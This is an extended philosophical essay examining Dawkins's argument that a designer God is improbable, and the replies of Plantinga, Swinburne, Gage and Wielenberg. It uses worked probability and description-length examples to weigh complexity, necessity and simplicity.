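Dawkins's earlier version of the argument, in *The Blind Watchmaker*, was also about explanation. He says that invoking a designer for the first DNA explains "precisely nothing", because it leaves the designer's origin unexplained. In his view, anyone who replies that God was always there might as well say the same of DNA. Philo makes a very similar point about the material world. Dawkins adds that an atheist before Darwin could have followed Hume and rejected God as a bad explanation while waiting for a better one, though he thinks that would have been unsatisfying.

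The later claim, that a designer is very improbable to begin with, is stronger than the claim that a designer fails to explain the world. It gives us a reason to disbelieve in a designer instead of only removing one reason to believe, and any other evidence for God, such as a report of a miracle, has to overcome that low starting probability. Dennett, whom Gage quotes, calls the argument "an unrebuttable refutation" and credits it to Philo, but Philo's speeches about the designer's ideas don't include the claim about probability.

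How much the stronger claim counts against a designer depends on the rival hypothesis. In his 2006 essay, Dawkins imagines the constants of physics as half a dozen dials, and says that a God who set them would be at least as improbable as the settings. Suppose each dial has 1,024 positions, only one of which permits life. Chance then gets all six right with a probability of 1 in 2^60. Suppose also that the designer has the same prior probability, 1 in 2^60, and would be certain to choose these settings. The designer hypothesis is then 2^60 times less probable than chance before the evidence is considered, but it makes the settings 2^60 times more probable, so the odds between the two hypotheses are even. A designer "at least as improbable" as the settings might therefore be as likely as not, given the evidence.

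If the designer were 10 bits more improbable than the settings, the odds would be 1,024 to 1 against it. Otherwise, to reach "almost certainly", Dawkins needs a rival explanation that does better than chance. For living things he has natural selection. For the constants he suggests a multiverse, a huge collection of universes with different constants, in which any observers must find themselves somewhere that permits life. Gage concedes the general point in a footnote but applies it in theism's favor, saying that even if God is a complex and improbable explanation, theism could still be very likely if the natural explanation were worse.

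### Dawkins's two definitions of complexity

In *The Blind Watchmaker*, Dawkins counts a thing as complex only if it has some quality that we could have specified in advance and that chance is very unlikely to produce. He imagines a philosopher objecting that we choose these qualities with hindsight. The philosopher notes that swallows fly and whales swim, but says a random lump of cells might turn out to be good at something else, like "clutching oily rags". Dawkins answers that an animal or plant must at least stay alive long enough to reproduce, and that there are vastly more ways of being dead than of being alive.

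Dawkins gave a different definition after debating Swinburne in June 2023, which Why Evolution Is True's *Richard Dawkins on the “simplicity” of God* (2023) quotes at length. He defines a thing's complexity as the smallest number of words, or more strictly bits, needed to describe it. Most of a centipede's segments are alike, so an anatomist can describe one and write "repeat", but most of a lobster's segments differ, so a book about its anatomy would be much longer. Only details that matter to what the thing is are supposed to count, which excludes the exact arrangement of a heap of junk.

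The two definitions can rank things in opposite orders. Suppose segments come in 16 kinds, so naming a kind takes 4 bits. A toy centipede has 100 segments of one kind, and a toy lobster has 20 segments in no particular pattern. Each description begins with one bit for whether to repeat a segment or list them all, and seven bits for the number of segments.

| Animal | Length of description | Chance that random segments match it |
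|---|---|---|
| Toy centipede | 1 + 7 + 4 = 12 bits | 1 in 2^400 |
| Toy lobster | 1 + 7 + 80 = 88 bits | 1 in 2^80 |

The centipede is much simpler to describe but much less likely to assemble by chance, because 100 random segments almost never all match. If each bit of description halves the prior probability, the centipede's prior is 1 in 4,096, even though its chance of random assembly is smaller than one divided by the number of atoms in the observable universe. So we can't infer something's prior probability from its chance of assembling at random.

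### Unlikely to assemble, or unlikely to exist?

When Dawkins says that God is statistically improbable, he is using the language of random assembly. But his conclusion that God almost certainly does not exist requires a low prior probability. To get from one to the other, we have to add up all the ways in which there might be a God:

P(God) = P(God assembled by chance) + P(a gradual process built God) + P(God exists without ever having been assembled).

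Calculations like Hoyle's make the probability that God was assembled by chance negligible, and believers agree that no gradual process built God. The remaining possibility is that God exists but was never assembled. If somebody gives this a probability of 1 in 1,000, the total probability that God exists is also about 1 in 1,000, whether the chance of random assembly is 1 in 2^400 or 1 in 2^4,000,000.

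Secular Frontier's *Atheistic Teleological Arguments, Part 5* (2011) makes this objection by comparing Dawkins with Hoyle. Hoyle's figure is irrelevant to evolution because natural selection is not chance assembly, and Dawkins's figure is irrelevant to God because God is not supposed to have been assembled by chance either. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, whom Wielenberg quotes, also says that nobody uses "God" to mean "a chance concatenation of atoms". Many believers add that God exists necessarily. Wielenberg thinks this defeats Dawkins's argument but raises the question, which Cleanthes asks in Part IX of the *Dialogues*, of why the material universe could not be the thing that exists necessarily.

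Dawkins could respond that a God who was never assembled is improbable too. In his 2006 essay, he says that intelligent things "come late into the universe", as products of evolution or some other gradual process, and therefore cannot have designed it. All the intelligent things we know of did come late, which is some reason to doubt that there is a mind with no history. But they all come from one planet and exist inside the universe, so they are weak evidence about a mind that might exist outside it.

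Dawkins could also get the kind of improbability he needs from his 2023 definition. If every bit of description halves the prior probability, a God who takes a million bits to describe is extremely improbable, whether or not anything ever assembled him. But Dawkins would have to show that God takes many bits to describe, and he would have to change his reason for exempting gradual processes. Natural selection would make complex animals less surprising because the process and its starting point have a fairly short description, and the same exemption would apply to anything else with a short description.

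### Can a simple thing make a more complex one?

Dawkins argues that a God who intelligently designed the machinery of DNA and proteins must have been "at least as complex and organized" as that machinery, and far more so if God also listens to prayers and forgives sins. He makes this claim only about designers, but it may seem odd given that he spends most of *The Blind Watchmaker* explaining how complex things come from simple ones. The philosopher Michael Ruse complains that Dawkins slips in a strange premise, that complexity needs greater complexity to explain it. Strickland reports this complaint in *The “who designed the designer?” objection to design arguments* but can't find the premise in Dawkins.

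Experience gives some support to Dawkins's premise that a designer must be at least as complex as what it designs. Every designer we have met has a brain, and Dawkins points out that the things a physics book describes are simpler than a single cell in its author's body. But the pattern may hold only because all these designers are animals. Philippe Gagnon, in *An Improbable God Between Simplicity and Complexity* (2013), asks what justifies claims about the designer's complexity. Wielenberg complains that Dawkins mostly repeats the premise instead of arguing for it. If Dawkins means physical complexity, his premise implies that only a physical thing could design a physical thing, and Wielenberg sees no reason to believe that.

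Dawkins probably means something else, since he says that God may not have a brain made of neurons and agrees with the theologian Keith Ward that God could be indivisible and still "internally complex". Secular Frontier considers what God's parts might then be. They cannot be physical if God has no body. They might be God's properties, but if God must have certain properties to be God, there was no chance of his lacking them. The best candidate is God's mental states, since Dawkins writes of a "giant consciousness" that monitors every particle and every prayer. We could then ask what share of the possible combinations of mental states would suit a creator. But that share is a probability only if all the combinations are equally likely, and nobody has suggested a process that might make them so.

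### Sophisticated or made of parts

Strickland thinks Dawkins confuses two meanings of "complex". A mind can be complex because it is sophisticated, for instance if it knows a great deal and does many things at once. A thing can also be complex because it has parts. According to Strickland, Dawkins shows that a designer would be sophisticated and concludes that it would have parts.

A serious objection to the four-step argument is that "complex" can be read in two ways, and each leaves a premise unsupported. If a complex thing is an arrangement of parts that chance would be unlikely to produce, it is easy to accept that complex things don't arise by chance, but we still need a reason to think that a designer has parts. If "complex" means sophisticated, a designer of the world is certainly complex, but we need a reason to think that sophisticated things are improbable.

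The best defence of Dawkins is that any mind able to choose and plan must hold a great deal of structured information. Suppose 1,000 farmers each pray for either rain or sunshine, which gives 2^1,000 possible combinations of requests. A mind that knows who asked for what must be in a different state for each combination, because otherwise it could not tell them apart. So it must be able to hold at least 1,000 bits, whatever it is made of. Dawkins seems to have something like this in mind when he writes about God receiving messages from millions of people at once and exclaims, "Such bandwidth!" Planning also requires information, because to choose one world over another for a reason, a mind must represent both worlds, or at least their relevant differences, and have some standard for comparing them.

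This defence avoids Strickland's objection because it does not mention parts. Gage would reply that, according to Aquinas, God knows everything in a single timeless act. But if that act would have been different had one farmer asked for sunshine instead of rain, it could still have taken 2^1,000 forms. Thomas Crean, another defender of divine simplicity, says we should not expect to imagine such knowledge, just as a dog could not imagine having a million oak trees as a single object of thought. Wielenberg agrees that there may be things we cannot understand, but he thinks that the less we understand God, the less God explains.

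The defence does not show that God is improbable, though. An empty hard drive can hold a trillion bits, but "a trillion zeros" is a short description of its contents. What a mind learns by listening to prayers comes from the people who pray. Once we have described all the prayers, we need to add very little to say that God knows them, so this knowledge adds little to the complexity of the hypothesis that God exists.

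The plan for the world is a better example for Dawkins, because a designer must have it before there is a world to copy it from. This brings his argument close to Smart's claim about a blueprint in God's mind. But even a planner with a vast amount of information might have a short description. For example, a designer might go through every possible world in turn and make the first one that meets a certain standard. It would have to hold enormous amounts of information while it worked, but the instructions for the search could be short. Most of the description's length would then come from the standard, and nobody knows how many bits it would take to state one such as "contains creatures who can love each other".

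### Gage's survey of simplicity

Gage considers whether Dawkins's argument works on any of several other meanings of "simple". He takes Dawkins to rely on the principle that a good explanation must be simpler than what it explains.

*Syntactic simplicity* depends on the number and length of a theory's basic principles. Dawkins states the God hypothesis in one sentence, and Gage concludes that the hypothesis is syntactically simple. But a single English sentence can refer to something that would take volumes to specify, so its length shows very little about how simple the hypothesis is.

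*Quantitative parsimony* is a preference for fewer things. By this measure, one God does far better than the multiverse. Some philosophers, including David Lewis, reject the measure. Gage asks whether we should automatically prefer the hypothesis that a brain has x cells to the hypothesis that it has x + 1. Dawkins does not accept the measure either, since he calls the multiverse extravagant but simple. His 2023 definition explains this view, because many universes that follow the same basic laws are like the similar segments of a centipede.

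*Qualitative parsimony* is a preference for fewer kinds of thing. Dawkins might say that the multiverse only adds more universes, whereas God would be a new kind of thing. Gage replies that we already know of minds, and that physicists introduce new kinds of thing, such as superstrings, whenever they need them. He also doubts that there is any principled way to count kinds.

Finally, Gage counts brute facts, those that a worldview leaves unexplained. He argues that theism has only one, a being with unlimited knowledge and power, whereas naturalism has many, including huge numbers of particles and the connections between brain states and conscious states. This comparison suits the dispute better than the others because Dawkins and his critics disagree about where explanation should stop. However, it counts God as one fact no matter how much God's mind contains, and Dawkins would say that this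 omits most of what theism leaves unexplained.

Gage's best counterexample to the principle is Neptune. The planet explained a few small irregularities in the orbit of Uranus but turned out to have its own atmosphere, climate and moons, so a good explanation can be more complex than what it explains. But the four-step argument does not rely on the principle. It allows for complex things that formed gradually, as Neptune did. Astronomers also had the advantage of already knowing about seven other planets.

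### Which designers the argument hits

Wielenberg thinks the argument may work against a God who is physical, complex and contingent, meaning that this God might not have existed. But he says no clear-thinking Jew, Christian or Muslim believes in such a God. He says the God they believe in is nonphysical, exists necessarily, and may be complex or simple.

More generally, the argument counts against any designer that is an arrangement of parts with no history to explain it. One example would be a supercomputer that appeared before the Big Bang with all its circuits already working. Its components could have been arranged in a vast number of other ways, almost all useless, and nothing made the working arrangement more likely than the rest. Saying that the computer had always existed would not help much, because we would still have no reason to expect that arrangement rather than a useless one.

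Dawkins's argument does not apply to designers with the right kind of history, such as an evolutionary one. Human engineers evolved, and Crick and Orgel's aliens would have evolved too. Dawkins is also willing to consider a designer of our universe who evolved in another one. These designers might be extremely complicated, but their complexity counts against them only if the processes that produced them were improbable.

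The argument also does not count against a designer that has no parts and a very short description, if such a thing could be a mind at all. The hardest case for the argument is the designer that matters most to believers, a mind with no body or history but with a detailed plan for the world. Hoyle's arithmetic does not apply to it because there is nothing to assemble. To show that it is improbable, Dawkins would have to show that a mind with such a plan takes a great many bits to describe.

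## Plantinga's tractors and the necessary being

*The Dawkins Confusion*, Plantinga's 2007 review of *The God Delusion* for the magazine Books & Culture, gives four replies to Dawkins's claim that God is improbable. Plantinga thinks Dawkins had relied on the claim for years. In *The Blind Watchmaker*, Dawkins answers objections to the idea that unguided evolution could have produced eyes and wings, and concludes that it did. Plantinga compares this to announcing that the dean has given him a $50,000 raise, on the grounds that nobody has shown it to be impossible. The step from "could have" to "did" would be much smaller for someone who already thought God extremely improbable, because without God there is nobody to guide evolution.

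### A God without parts

Plantinga begins by denying that God is complex, and gives two reasons. The first is the doctrine of divine simplicity. Aquinas held that God is identical to his properties and that his essence is identical to his existence, and the Belgic Confession, a sixteenth-century Protestant statement of faith, also calls God simple. The second reason is that a complex thing must have parts by Dawkins's own definition, and Plantinga says that God has none because he is a spirit, not a material object.

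Plantinga cannot easily rely on the first reason, because he had argued against the full doctrine of divine simplicity in *Does God Have a Nature?* (1980). He argued there that if God is identical with each of his properties, then God is a property, and a property cannot know or love anyone. In the review he presents the doctrine only as what classical theologians believed. His case therefore depends mostly on Dawkins's definition, and he is right if that definition is taken literally.

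The best answer is that structure need not be physical. A tune has the same structure whether someone hums it, prints it or only remembers it. Wielenberg quotes the philosopher Gregory Ganssle, another critic of Dawkins, who thinks Dawkins must mean that God's life requires a complex but nonphysical mental structure. Strickland makes a similar point against Craig's claim that minds are simple because they are immaterial. Even if minds are immaterial, that rules out only physical complexity.

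Dougherty and Gage, in *New Atheist Approaches to Religion*, suggest an exercise for anyone who still thinks God is more complex than the world. The person writes down every property of God, including any subdivisions of his mind, and then lists the attributes of everything in nature on another sheet, beginning with aardvarks. They expect the list about God to be much shorter. It would be, but God's sheet can say "knows everything about aardvarks" in one line, while nature's sheet needs many pages to list the facts about them. That line is a fair summary if God learns about aardvarks by looking at them, but if he planned them, it leaves out the details of his plan.

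A believer could return to the full doctrine and deny that God has distinct thoughts. Wielenberg worries that such a God is too obscure to explain anything. He suggests that the hypothesis may amount to the claim that a "largely incomprehensible something-or-other" created the universe, which some atheists would have little reason to reject. That hypothesis might have a very low complexity penalty, but it gains almost nothing in fit because nobody can say what a something-or-other would be likely to create.

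The doctrine also faces a problem that philosophers call modal collapse. If God's choice to make this world is identical with God, and God could not have been different, then he could not have chosen differently, and the world is as necessary as he is. Some defenders reply that God's act would have been the same whichever world resulted. But then nothing about God explains why this world exists rather than another.

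### Does a mind have to be assembled?

Plantinga next supposes, for the sake of argument, that a being is more complex the more it knows, so that an omniscient God is highly complex. He asks why that should make God improbable. Under materialism, the view that everything is physical, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for elementary particles to fall into an arrangement that knew so much. But if materialism is true there is no God, so an argument for God's improbability that starts from materialism begs the question.

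Dawkins could avoid begging the question by offering evidence for materialism instead of assuming it. Head injuries, drugs and sleep all change how people think, which suggests that thought depends on brains. Let m be someone's confidence in materialism, based on evidence of this kind. Then

P(God) = (1 − m) × P(God, if materialism is false).

If m is 0.9, the probability of God is at most 0.1. That is a penalty of at least 3.3 bits, which matters but does not support the claim that God "almost certainly does not exist". The evidence also concerns humans and other animals, so someone could accept that our thoughts depend on brains and still believe in a mind without one.

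Dawkins's 2023 definition of complexity as description length gives him a better answer, because it doesn't depend on particles. Plantinga has a good reply to an argument about assembly but not to one about description length. Dawkins would still have to show that God takes many bits to describe.

### Necessary existence and a digit of pi

In his third reply, Plantinga says that according to classical theism God is a necessary being, one that could not have failed to exist. Philosophers often describe a necessary being as one that exists in every possible world, where a possible world is a complete way things might have been. Plantinga says that if God is such a being, the probability that he exists is 1. Dawkins would therefore need an argument that there is no necessary being with God's attributes, and Plantinga thinks nobody has given a decent one.

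"Probability" here can mean an objective chance, which doesn't depend on what anybody knows, or a credence, which is how confident someone should be given what they know. For example, nobody has computed the digit of pi in decimal place 10^100. If it is a 7, it could not have been anything else, so the chance that it is a 7 is 1. But someone who has not computed it should give each of the ten possible digits a credence of one tenth.

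Evidence can also change our credence about a necessary truth. Suppose a program is right about such digits nine times out of ten, and otherwise is equally likely to print any of the nine wrong digits. If it prints a 7, our credence in 7 should rise from 10% to 90%, even though the digit is no more or less necessary than before.

Suppose we agree that God exists necessarily or not at all, and let q be our credence that he does. Then the chance that God exists is 1 if he does and 0 if he does not, and our overall credence is

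q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q.

An atheist could use Plantinga's reasoning to conclude that the probability that God exists is 0, because if no necessary God exists, none could have existed. Plantinga and the atheist each reach their probability by assuming an answer to the question in dispute, which is whether a necessary God exists.

Adding "necessary" to a designer's definition also doesn't make that designer more credible. Imagine 1,024 candidate designers, each defined as a necessary being and the sole creator of everything else, but with different plans. At most one of them exists, so our credences in them can't add up to more than 1. If we have no reason to favor one over another, each gets a credence of at most 1 in 1,024, which is a penalty of at least 10 bits.

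A believer might say that a necessary God is at least possible. If he exists necessarily in some possible world, then he exists in every world, including ours. Plantinga has defended an argument of this kind elsewhere. But "possible" may mean only that nothing we know rules something out. In that sense it is possible that the digit is a 7 and possible that it is a 3, though at least one of these is false in every possible world. An atheist could start from the possibility that there is no God and conclude by the same logic that God is impossible.

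Standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, but that rule describes an ideal reasoner who never has to calculate anything, so it might not be a good objection to the pi example. The rule also may not apply to God. In an interview in Why Evolution Is True's *Gary Gutting interviews Michael Ruse and asks him why he coddles religion* (2014), Ruse says that God's necessity is traditionally not logical necessity. Many philosophers think that water is necessarily H₂O, though this is not a truth of logic, and it would have been unreasonable to be certain of it before anyone had done the chemistry.

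### Evidence for a God whose probability is already 1

Defenders of theism also treat the probability of God as a credence when they weigh evidence. Ganssle thinks God's existence is best thought of as necessary, but he told an interviewer, in the Evangelical Philosophical Society's *A Reasonable God* (2010), that Dawkins is right about one kind of evidence against God. If there is no God, living things must have developed over a long time by some natural process, which is what we find. God could have used the same process, but he could also have created everything in a moment or in seven days. Ganssle accepts that this raises the probability of atheism. For example, if slow natural development is certain without God and has a probability of 1/4 with him, the evidence favours atheism by two bits.

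Ganssle then mentions four features of the world that he thinks point the other way: stable natural laws, consciousness, free will and objective moral obligations. Weighing evidence like this makes sense only if the probability that God exists is between 0 and 1, because no evidence can raise or lower a probability of 1. The same is true of the fine-tuning argument, which Plantinga defends in his review of Dawkins. He says that constants suitable for life are much less improbable if there is a God who wanted them, so he has to consider how probable they would be if there were no God.

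Plantinga's best-known argument against naturalism, roughly the view that there is no God or anything like God, raises a similar difficulty. He argues that if naturalism and evolution were both true, our minds would probably not be reliable, so a naturalist has no good reason to trust any belief, including naturalism. If the probability in this argument is an objective chance, the argument seems to need naturalism to be at least possible, since it is hard to see how anything could have a low chance in an impossible situation. But if naturalism is possible, God does not exist in every possible world. So if God exists either necessarily or not at all, God does not exist. Wunder (2015), in *The modality of theism and probabilistic natural theology*, concludes that Plantinga's argument and his view that God's existence is not contingent together appear to imply that theism is necessarily false.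 Hendricks (2018), in *Response to Wunder*, answers that a modest revision of Plantinga's argument makes this objection irrelevant.

Plantinga could also avoid the difficulty by treating the probability as a credence. But then he could not tell Dawkins that God's probability is 1 merely because God, if he exists, exists necessarily.

### A necessary God or a necessary universe

Ganssle uses necessity for a different purpose, to argue that God needs no outside explanation. In a 2008 paper that Wielenberg quotes, Ganssle says that God set up the laws of nature and is not subject to them, so there seems to be nothing outside God for his existence to depend on. Ganssle concludes that if God exists, his existence is best thought of as necessary. Strickland reports a later version, in which God is internally complex but needs no designer because he could not have been otherwise.

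This is a better reply than Plantinga's claim about probability, because it does not try to settle whether God exists. If God exists necessarily, asking who made him is a mistake, like asking who made a digit of pi a 7. But something can depend on nothing without being necessary. Russell thought the universe depends on nothing and just happens to exist, and the same could be true of a God. Dougherty and Gage note that theists disagree here, since Plantinga thinks God is logically necessary and Swinburne leaves God's existence unexplained.

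Gage uses an argument from Aquinas to defend the need for something necessary. If each thing might not have existed and owes its existence to another such thing, then adding more things to the series does not explain why there is a series at all. Gage rejects Dawkins's suggestion that the explanation might stop at a Big Bang singularity, because a singularity might not have existed either.

Wielenberg asks how we could know that. He develops a remark by Cleanthes in Part IX of Hume's *Dialogues* into an argument he calls Cleanthes' Gambit. If a complex God can exist necessarily, perhaps the complex universe exists necessarily instead. Wielenberg argues that this would account for the universe equally well and is simpler because it leaves out God. Stars and animals seem contingent because they come and go, but the necessary thing might be the whole of space and time, a four-dimensional object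 that includes every beginning and end. We can imagine that the universe never existed, but we can imagine this of God too. Plantinga says that God's existence is necessary but not self-evident to us, and Wielenberg sees no reason why the same could not be true of the universe.

Wielenberg shows that someone who believes in a complex necessary God has trouble ruling out a complex necessary universe. He does not claim to have shown that the universe is necessary, and he points out that the Gambit's conclusion is compatible with God's existence. Aquinas can rule out a complex necessary universe because he thinks anything composed of different things needs a cause to unite them. But then God cannot be composed of different things either, and we return to the God who may be too obscure to explain anything. Wielenberg also considers a compromise, a simple mind with complex ideas. An omniscient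 mind knows every real number, so it must have either infinitely many ideas or one infinitely complex idea. If God is necessarily omniscient, that complexity exists necessarily too.

If God and the universe might both be necessary, necessity favors neither hypothesis. We still have to compare how much each one assumes and how well it predicts what we see.

### Tractors on another planet

Plantinga's last reply is to Dawkins's claim that a designer explains "precisely nothing" about the first DNA. He imagines explorers who land on a planet orbiting a distant star and find objects that look and work just like tractors. Their leader says that intelligent beings must have built them. A first-year philosophy student objects that this explains nothing, because the builders would have to be at least as complex as the tractors. Plantinga thinks we would advise the student to go home and take another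 philosophy course.

He is right about the student. The leader is giving a local explanation, which explains one complex thing by another. An ultimate explanation would account for why there are any complex things at all, and nobody on the expedition was trying to give one. Dougherty and Gage use the example of a hammer. Until we can explain humans, a human has more unexplained organisation than a hammer, but we can still explain hammers by the people who make them.

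The best answer to Plantinga is that the explorers already know that intelligent beings exist on at least one planet, and roughly how such beings arise. Suppose they give builders on this planet a prior probability of only 1 in 2^30, about one in a billion. Suppose also that the objects would have a probability of 1 in 2^20 if there were builders, since most builders would make something else, and 1 in 2^1,000 if there were not. The builder hypothesis then loses 30 bits for its low prior and gains 980 from the evidence, so the odds favor the leader's conclusion by 950 bits.

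An exact description of one of these builders might take billions of bits, but the calculation does not use that number. The leader claims only that there were builders of some kind, and evolution can produce builders from simple beginnings. As with Collins's dome on Mars, the inference works because the complexity of the builders does not make them correspondingly improbable. Dawkins can accept this, since he exempts anything built by a gradual process. The tractor example refutes his early claim that a complex designer explains nothing, but not his later claim that a designer with no such history is improbable.

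UMass Open Thought's *Dawkins and Plantinga on Design* (2013) quotes a later version in which the objects look and work just like a 1941 Allis Chalmers, an American tractor. The explorers' background knowledge matters even more here, because if the objects matched that model in every detail, the leader should suspect that somebody had brought them from Earth or had at least seen such a tractor there.

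### Where explanations stop

Dawkins also complains that theists cannot explain organised complexity in general, whereas evolution shows how it can arise from something simple. Plantinga, taking mind as his example, agrees that theists cannot give an ultimate explanation of it, because on their view nothing explains God. But he replies that explanations come to an end on every view, and that materialists cannot explain why there are elementary particles. He concludes that demanding an ultimate explanation of mind begs the question against theism, which treats mind as basic.

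This is a fair answer to anyone who rejects God merely because God is unexplained, but it leaves open which stopping place is better. Dougherty and Gage compare the choice to choosing between two sets of axioms in logic. Both sets may have infinitely many consequences, but logicians count it as progress when they can derive one axiom from the others and so start with fewer. Dougherty and Gage suggest comparing theism and naturalism in the same way, by their most basic assumptions.

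As with Gage's count of brute facts, the result depends on what counts as one assumption. Every electron has the same mass, charge and spin, so a short description covers all of them. A mind whose plan for the world took a million pages to write out would be a much larger assumption. But a materialist must also state the laws and the initial conditions, and that description may be long. Plantinga shows that both sides have to stop explaining somewhere, but he does not say how much either side assumes at that point.

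### From a planet to the whole universe

Plantinga applies the tractor example to life on Earth, not to the universe. He says that a believer who invokes God as the creator of life is explaining only one kind of organised complexity, and can do so even if God is complex too. This is reasonable for someone who already believes in God, like an explorer who knew before landing that the planet had inhabitants. Someone who does not believe has to include the prior probability that God exists in the calculation, and the tractor example does not help to estimate it.

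The case is harder to extend to a designer of the whole universe. The explorers can use what they know about evolution, engineering and farming because they are not trying to explain those things. Someone explaining the whole universe cannot use such knowledge in the same way, because everything we know about how minds arise concerns processes inside the universe, which depend on the laws that the designer is supposed to explain.

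Gage's point that we already know of minds helps only a little here. Knowing about human minds may make a further mind easier to describe, but it does not make it likely that a mind exists with no history. The alien builders are similar to us in the way that matters most for their probability, since they, unlike God, could have evolved as we did.

Suppose the explorers knew that no living thing had ever evolved anywhere near the planet, and that nobody could have travelled there. They might still suspect a designer, because chance would explain the tractors so poorly. With the same gain of 980 bits, a mind without any history would be a better explanation than chance if the penalty for assuming it was 100 bits. If the penalty was 1,000 bits, as large as the improbability of the tractors, chance would be the better explanation by 20 bits.

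## Swinburne's case that God is the simplest kind of person

Swinburne thinks that a mind with no history carries a low complexity penalty. He doesn't give a figure in bits, but he argues that God is the simplest kind of person there could be, and simpler than any lifeless thing that could explain the universe equally well. If he is right, Dawkins's Boeing 747 argument fails because a designer need not be complex, and accepting everything Plantinga's critics say about prior probability does little harm to theism.

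### Why only fit and simplicity remain

In *God as the Simplest Explanation of the Universe*, Swinburne gives four criteria for a probable explanation. It should make the evidence likely when the evidence would otherwise be unlikely. It should agree with what we know about neighbouring subjects, which he calls background evidence. It should be simple. It should also have small scope, because a broader hypothesis has more ways to be wrong.

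A detective can use all four, but Swinburne thinks that someone explaining the whole universe can use only two. A theory of everything leaves little or no background evidence outside it, and its rivals are also theories of everything, so they have the same scope. If two such theories fit the evidence equally well, we have to choose the simpler one, as we did with the three manuscript pages that one philosopher or three might have written.

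Swinburne also imagines a rival to general relativity that fits every observation so far equally well, but predicts that gravity will follow different equations from tomorrow, when the galaxies reach a certain average distance apart. The rest of physics doesn't favor Einstein's theory over this rival, since we could alter the rest of physics to fit the rival. We still believe Einstein's theory, and Swinburne concludes that simplicity must itself be evidence of truth.

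Dropping the background evidence helps theism less than it may seem to. Dawkins relies on the facts that every mind we know of depends on a brain and that minds came late in the history of the universe. A theory of everything can't treat these facts as background, so they become part of the evidence it has to explain. A theist therefore has to say how probable they would be if there were a God.

### Few things and familiar properties

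For Swinburne, a hypothesis is simpler if it mentions fewer things, kinds of thing, properties and kinds of property, and if the mathematical relations between them are simpler. The properties should also be familiar ones that we can pick out by experience. "All emeralds are green" is simpler than "all emeralds are grue", where "grue" means green before 2050 and blue afterwards, because to understand "grue" we need the idea of a date as well as a color.

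He applies the same rules to people. If a man walks one mile at three miles an hour on one day and two miles at the same speed on another, we say that he can walk at least two miles at that speed, rather than crediting him with a separate power for each day. This single power explains both walks and lets us predict what he can do on a third day.

Swinburne judges which of two mathematical ideas is simpler by whether we can understand one without the other. We can understand 4 without 5, but he thinks we can understand 5 only as 4 + 1, so 4 is simpler. By the same test, multiplication is simpler than raising to a power.

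Swinburne thinks "no limit" is simpler than a large finite limit, partly because everyone understands "all" and "none", but few people have any grasp of a particular thirty-digit number. A being whose power has no limits has zero limits, and zero is a simple number. We can put his point in bits by supposing that a god could lift at most 7,340,196 tonnes. Picking out that number from all those up to about eight million would take about 23 bits, whereas saying that the god could lift any weight requires no such number. We would also want to know why the limit was not one tonne higher.

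### From power to knowledge and goodness

Swinburne then says that any person must exist for some time, have some power to act intentionally, make choices, and have some true beliefs, at least about what it can do. The simplest person, he says, has no limits on any of these except those of logic.

A person with no limit on its life is everlasting, and one with no limit on its power is omnipotent, so whatever it chooses to bring about happens if it is logically possible. Perfect freedom, in Swinburne's sense, means that no non-rational desires influence the person's choices. He counts this as the absence of a property, and says that an absence is always simpler than a presence.

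Swinburne argues that much of God's knowledge follows from his power. God can't choose to start a third world war without knowing that there have been two already, or choose to make a prime number of planets greater than seven without knowing that there is such a number. Any past event or necessary truth could be part of the description of some possible choice, so Swinburne concludes that an omnipotent person knows all of them. He thinks the basic truths of morality are necessary, so God knows those too.

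The last property on Swinburne's list is goodness. He holds that anyone who believes an action is good has some desire to do it, and that the desire is stronger the better the action seems. People do wrong because other desires conflict with this one. God has no other desires, so he always does the best action if there is one. A footnote reduces the whole list to a single essential property, everlasting omnipotence, and the absence of another.

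Swinburne's derivation gives God knowledge only of the past and of necessary truths. Suppose God will freely choose tomorrow between two equally good actions. If he already had a belief about his choice, he would still be free to make that belief false, so it could be true only by luck and would not be knowledge. To know all his future choices, he would need something to settle them in advance. Whenever there was no best action, he would need a particular non-rational desire for one of the options, and all these desires would make him very complicated. Swinburne admits that this limited omniscience is not the simplest kind of knowledge, but says that it belongs to the simplest kind of person.

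Swinburne also has to explain how someone who knows so much can be simple. He thinks a belief is a property of the believer, not an object in the mind, so God's mind need not contain an enormous collection of objects. On his view, we identify a belief by how people usually acquire it and how it affects their behaviour. When we look out of a window, we acquire countless beliefs at once about what is there, and we can later pick one out and put it into words, such as "there is a tree outside". He says God's knowledge is like this, except that it covers the whole universe, including the insides of things.

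The comparison shows that beliefs need not be separate items, but a single state can still hold a lot of detail. Swinburne's better defence, which also applied to the farmers' prayers, is that God's knowledge adds little to the hypothesis once we have described what he knows.

### Whether moral beliefs move anyone to act

Swinburne also considers a lifeless alternative to God, a single particle with no size that has the power to produce a good universe. He says it would need more properties than God. Besides the power, the particle would need what he calls a liability, a built-in tendency to use that power. It would need a second power, to stop other things from causing harm, and a tendency to use that as well. Because it is physical, it would also have to be in a particular place and have effects there that it doesn't have elsewhere. God needs no built-in tendency, because seeing that something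 is good is enough to make him want to do it. Swinburne calls this the primary reason God is the simpler explanation.

So his case depends heavily on a disputed claim about motivation. Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that reason alone never moves anyone to act, and that a desire is always needed too. If that is right, an omnipotent person with no desires except those that reason supplies would know everything about good and evil and do nothing about it. We could add a basic desire for the good, but that would be an extra property much like the particle's tendency. A basic desire for evil seems no more complicated, so we would need some other reason to expect a good God rather than a wicked one.

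### Zero, one and infinity

The philosopher Jeremy Gwiazda published two papers against Swinburne's argument in 2009. In *Richard Swinburne, The Existence of God, and Principle P*, he argues that Swinburne does not adequately support the principle that infinite values are simpler than large finite ones. Miller (2015), in *Is theism a simple hypothesis?*, defends Swinburne but sets out the objections in detail. The mathematical argument fails because we can understand either infinity or a large finite number first. For example, we can understand a googolplex, which is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros, without any idea of infinity.

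Miller adds that larger infinities make the problem worse. Mathematicians have proved that some infinite collections are larger than others, and there seems to be no reason for God's knowledge to match the smallest infinity. But to understand the larger ones, a student has to follow a proof that is harder to grasp than a googolplex.

Swinburne's other way of putting it, that God has zero limits, avoids large numbers, but Miller is uneasy about this too. The simplicity of a quantity can depend on how we measure it. A similar problem arises in probability theory. If a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 cm and all lengths are equally likely, half the cubes will have sides shorter than half a centimetre. If all face areas up to 1 cm² are equally likely instead, only a quarter will. The description "cubes of up to 1 cm" doesn't determine which assumption to use. Likewise, omnipotence has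 the value zero if we measure God's lack of power but is infinite if we measure his power, and Miller thinks power is the more natural thing to measure.

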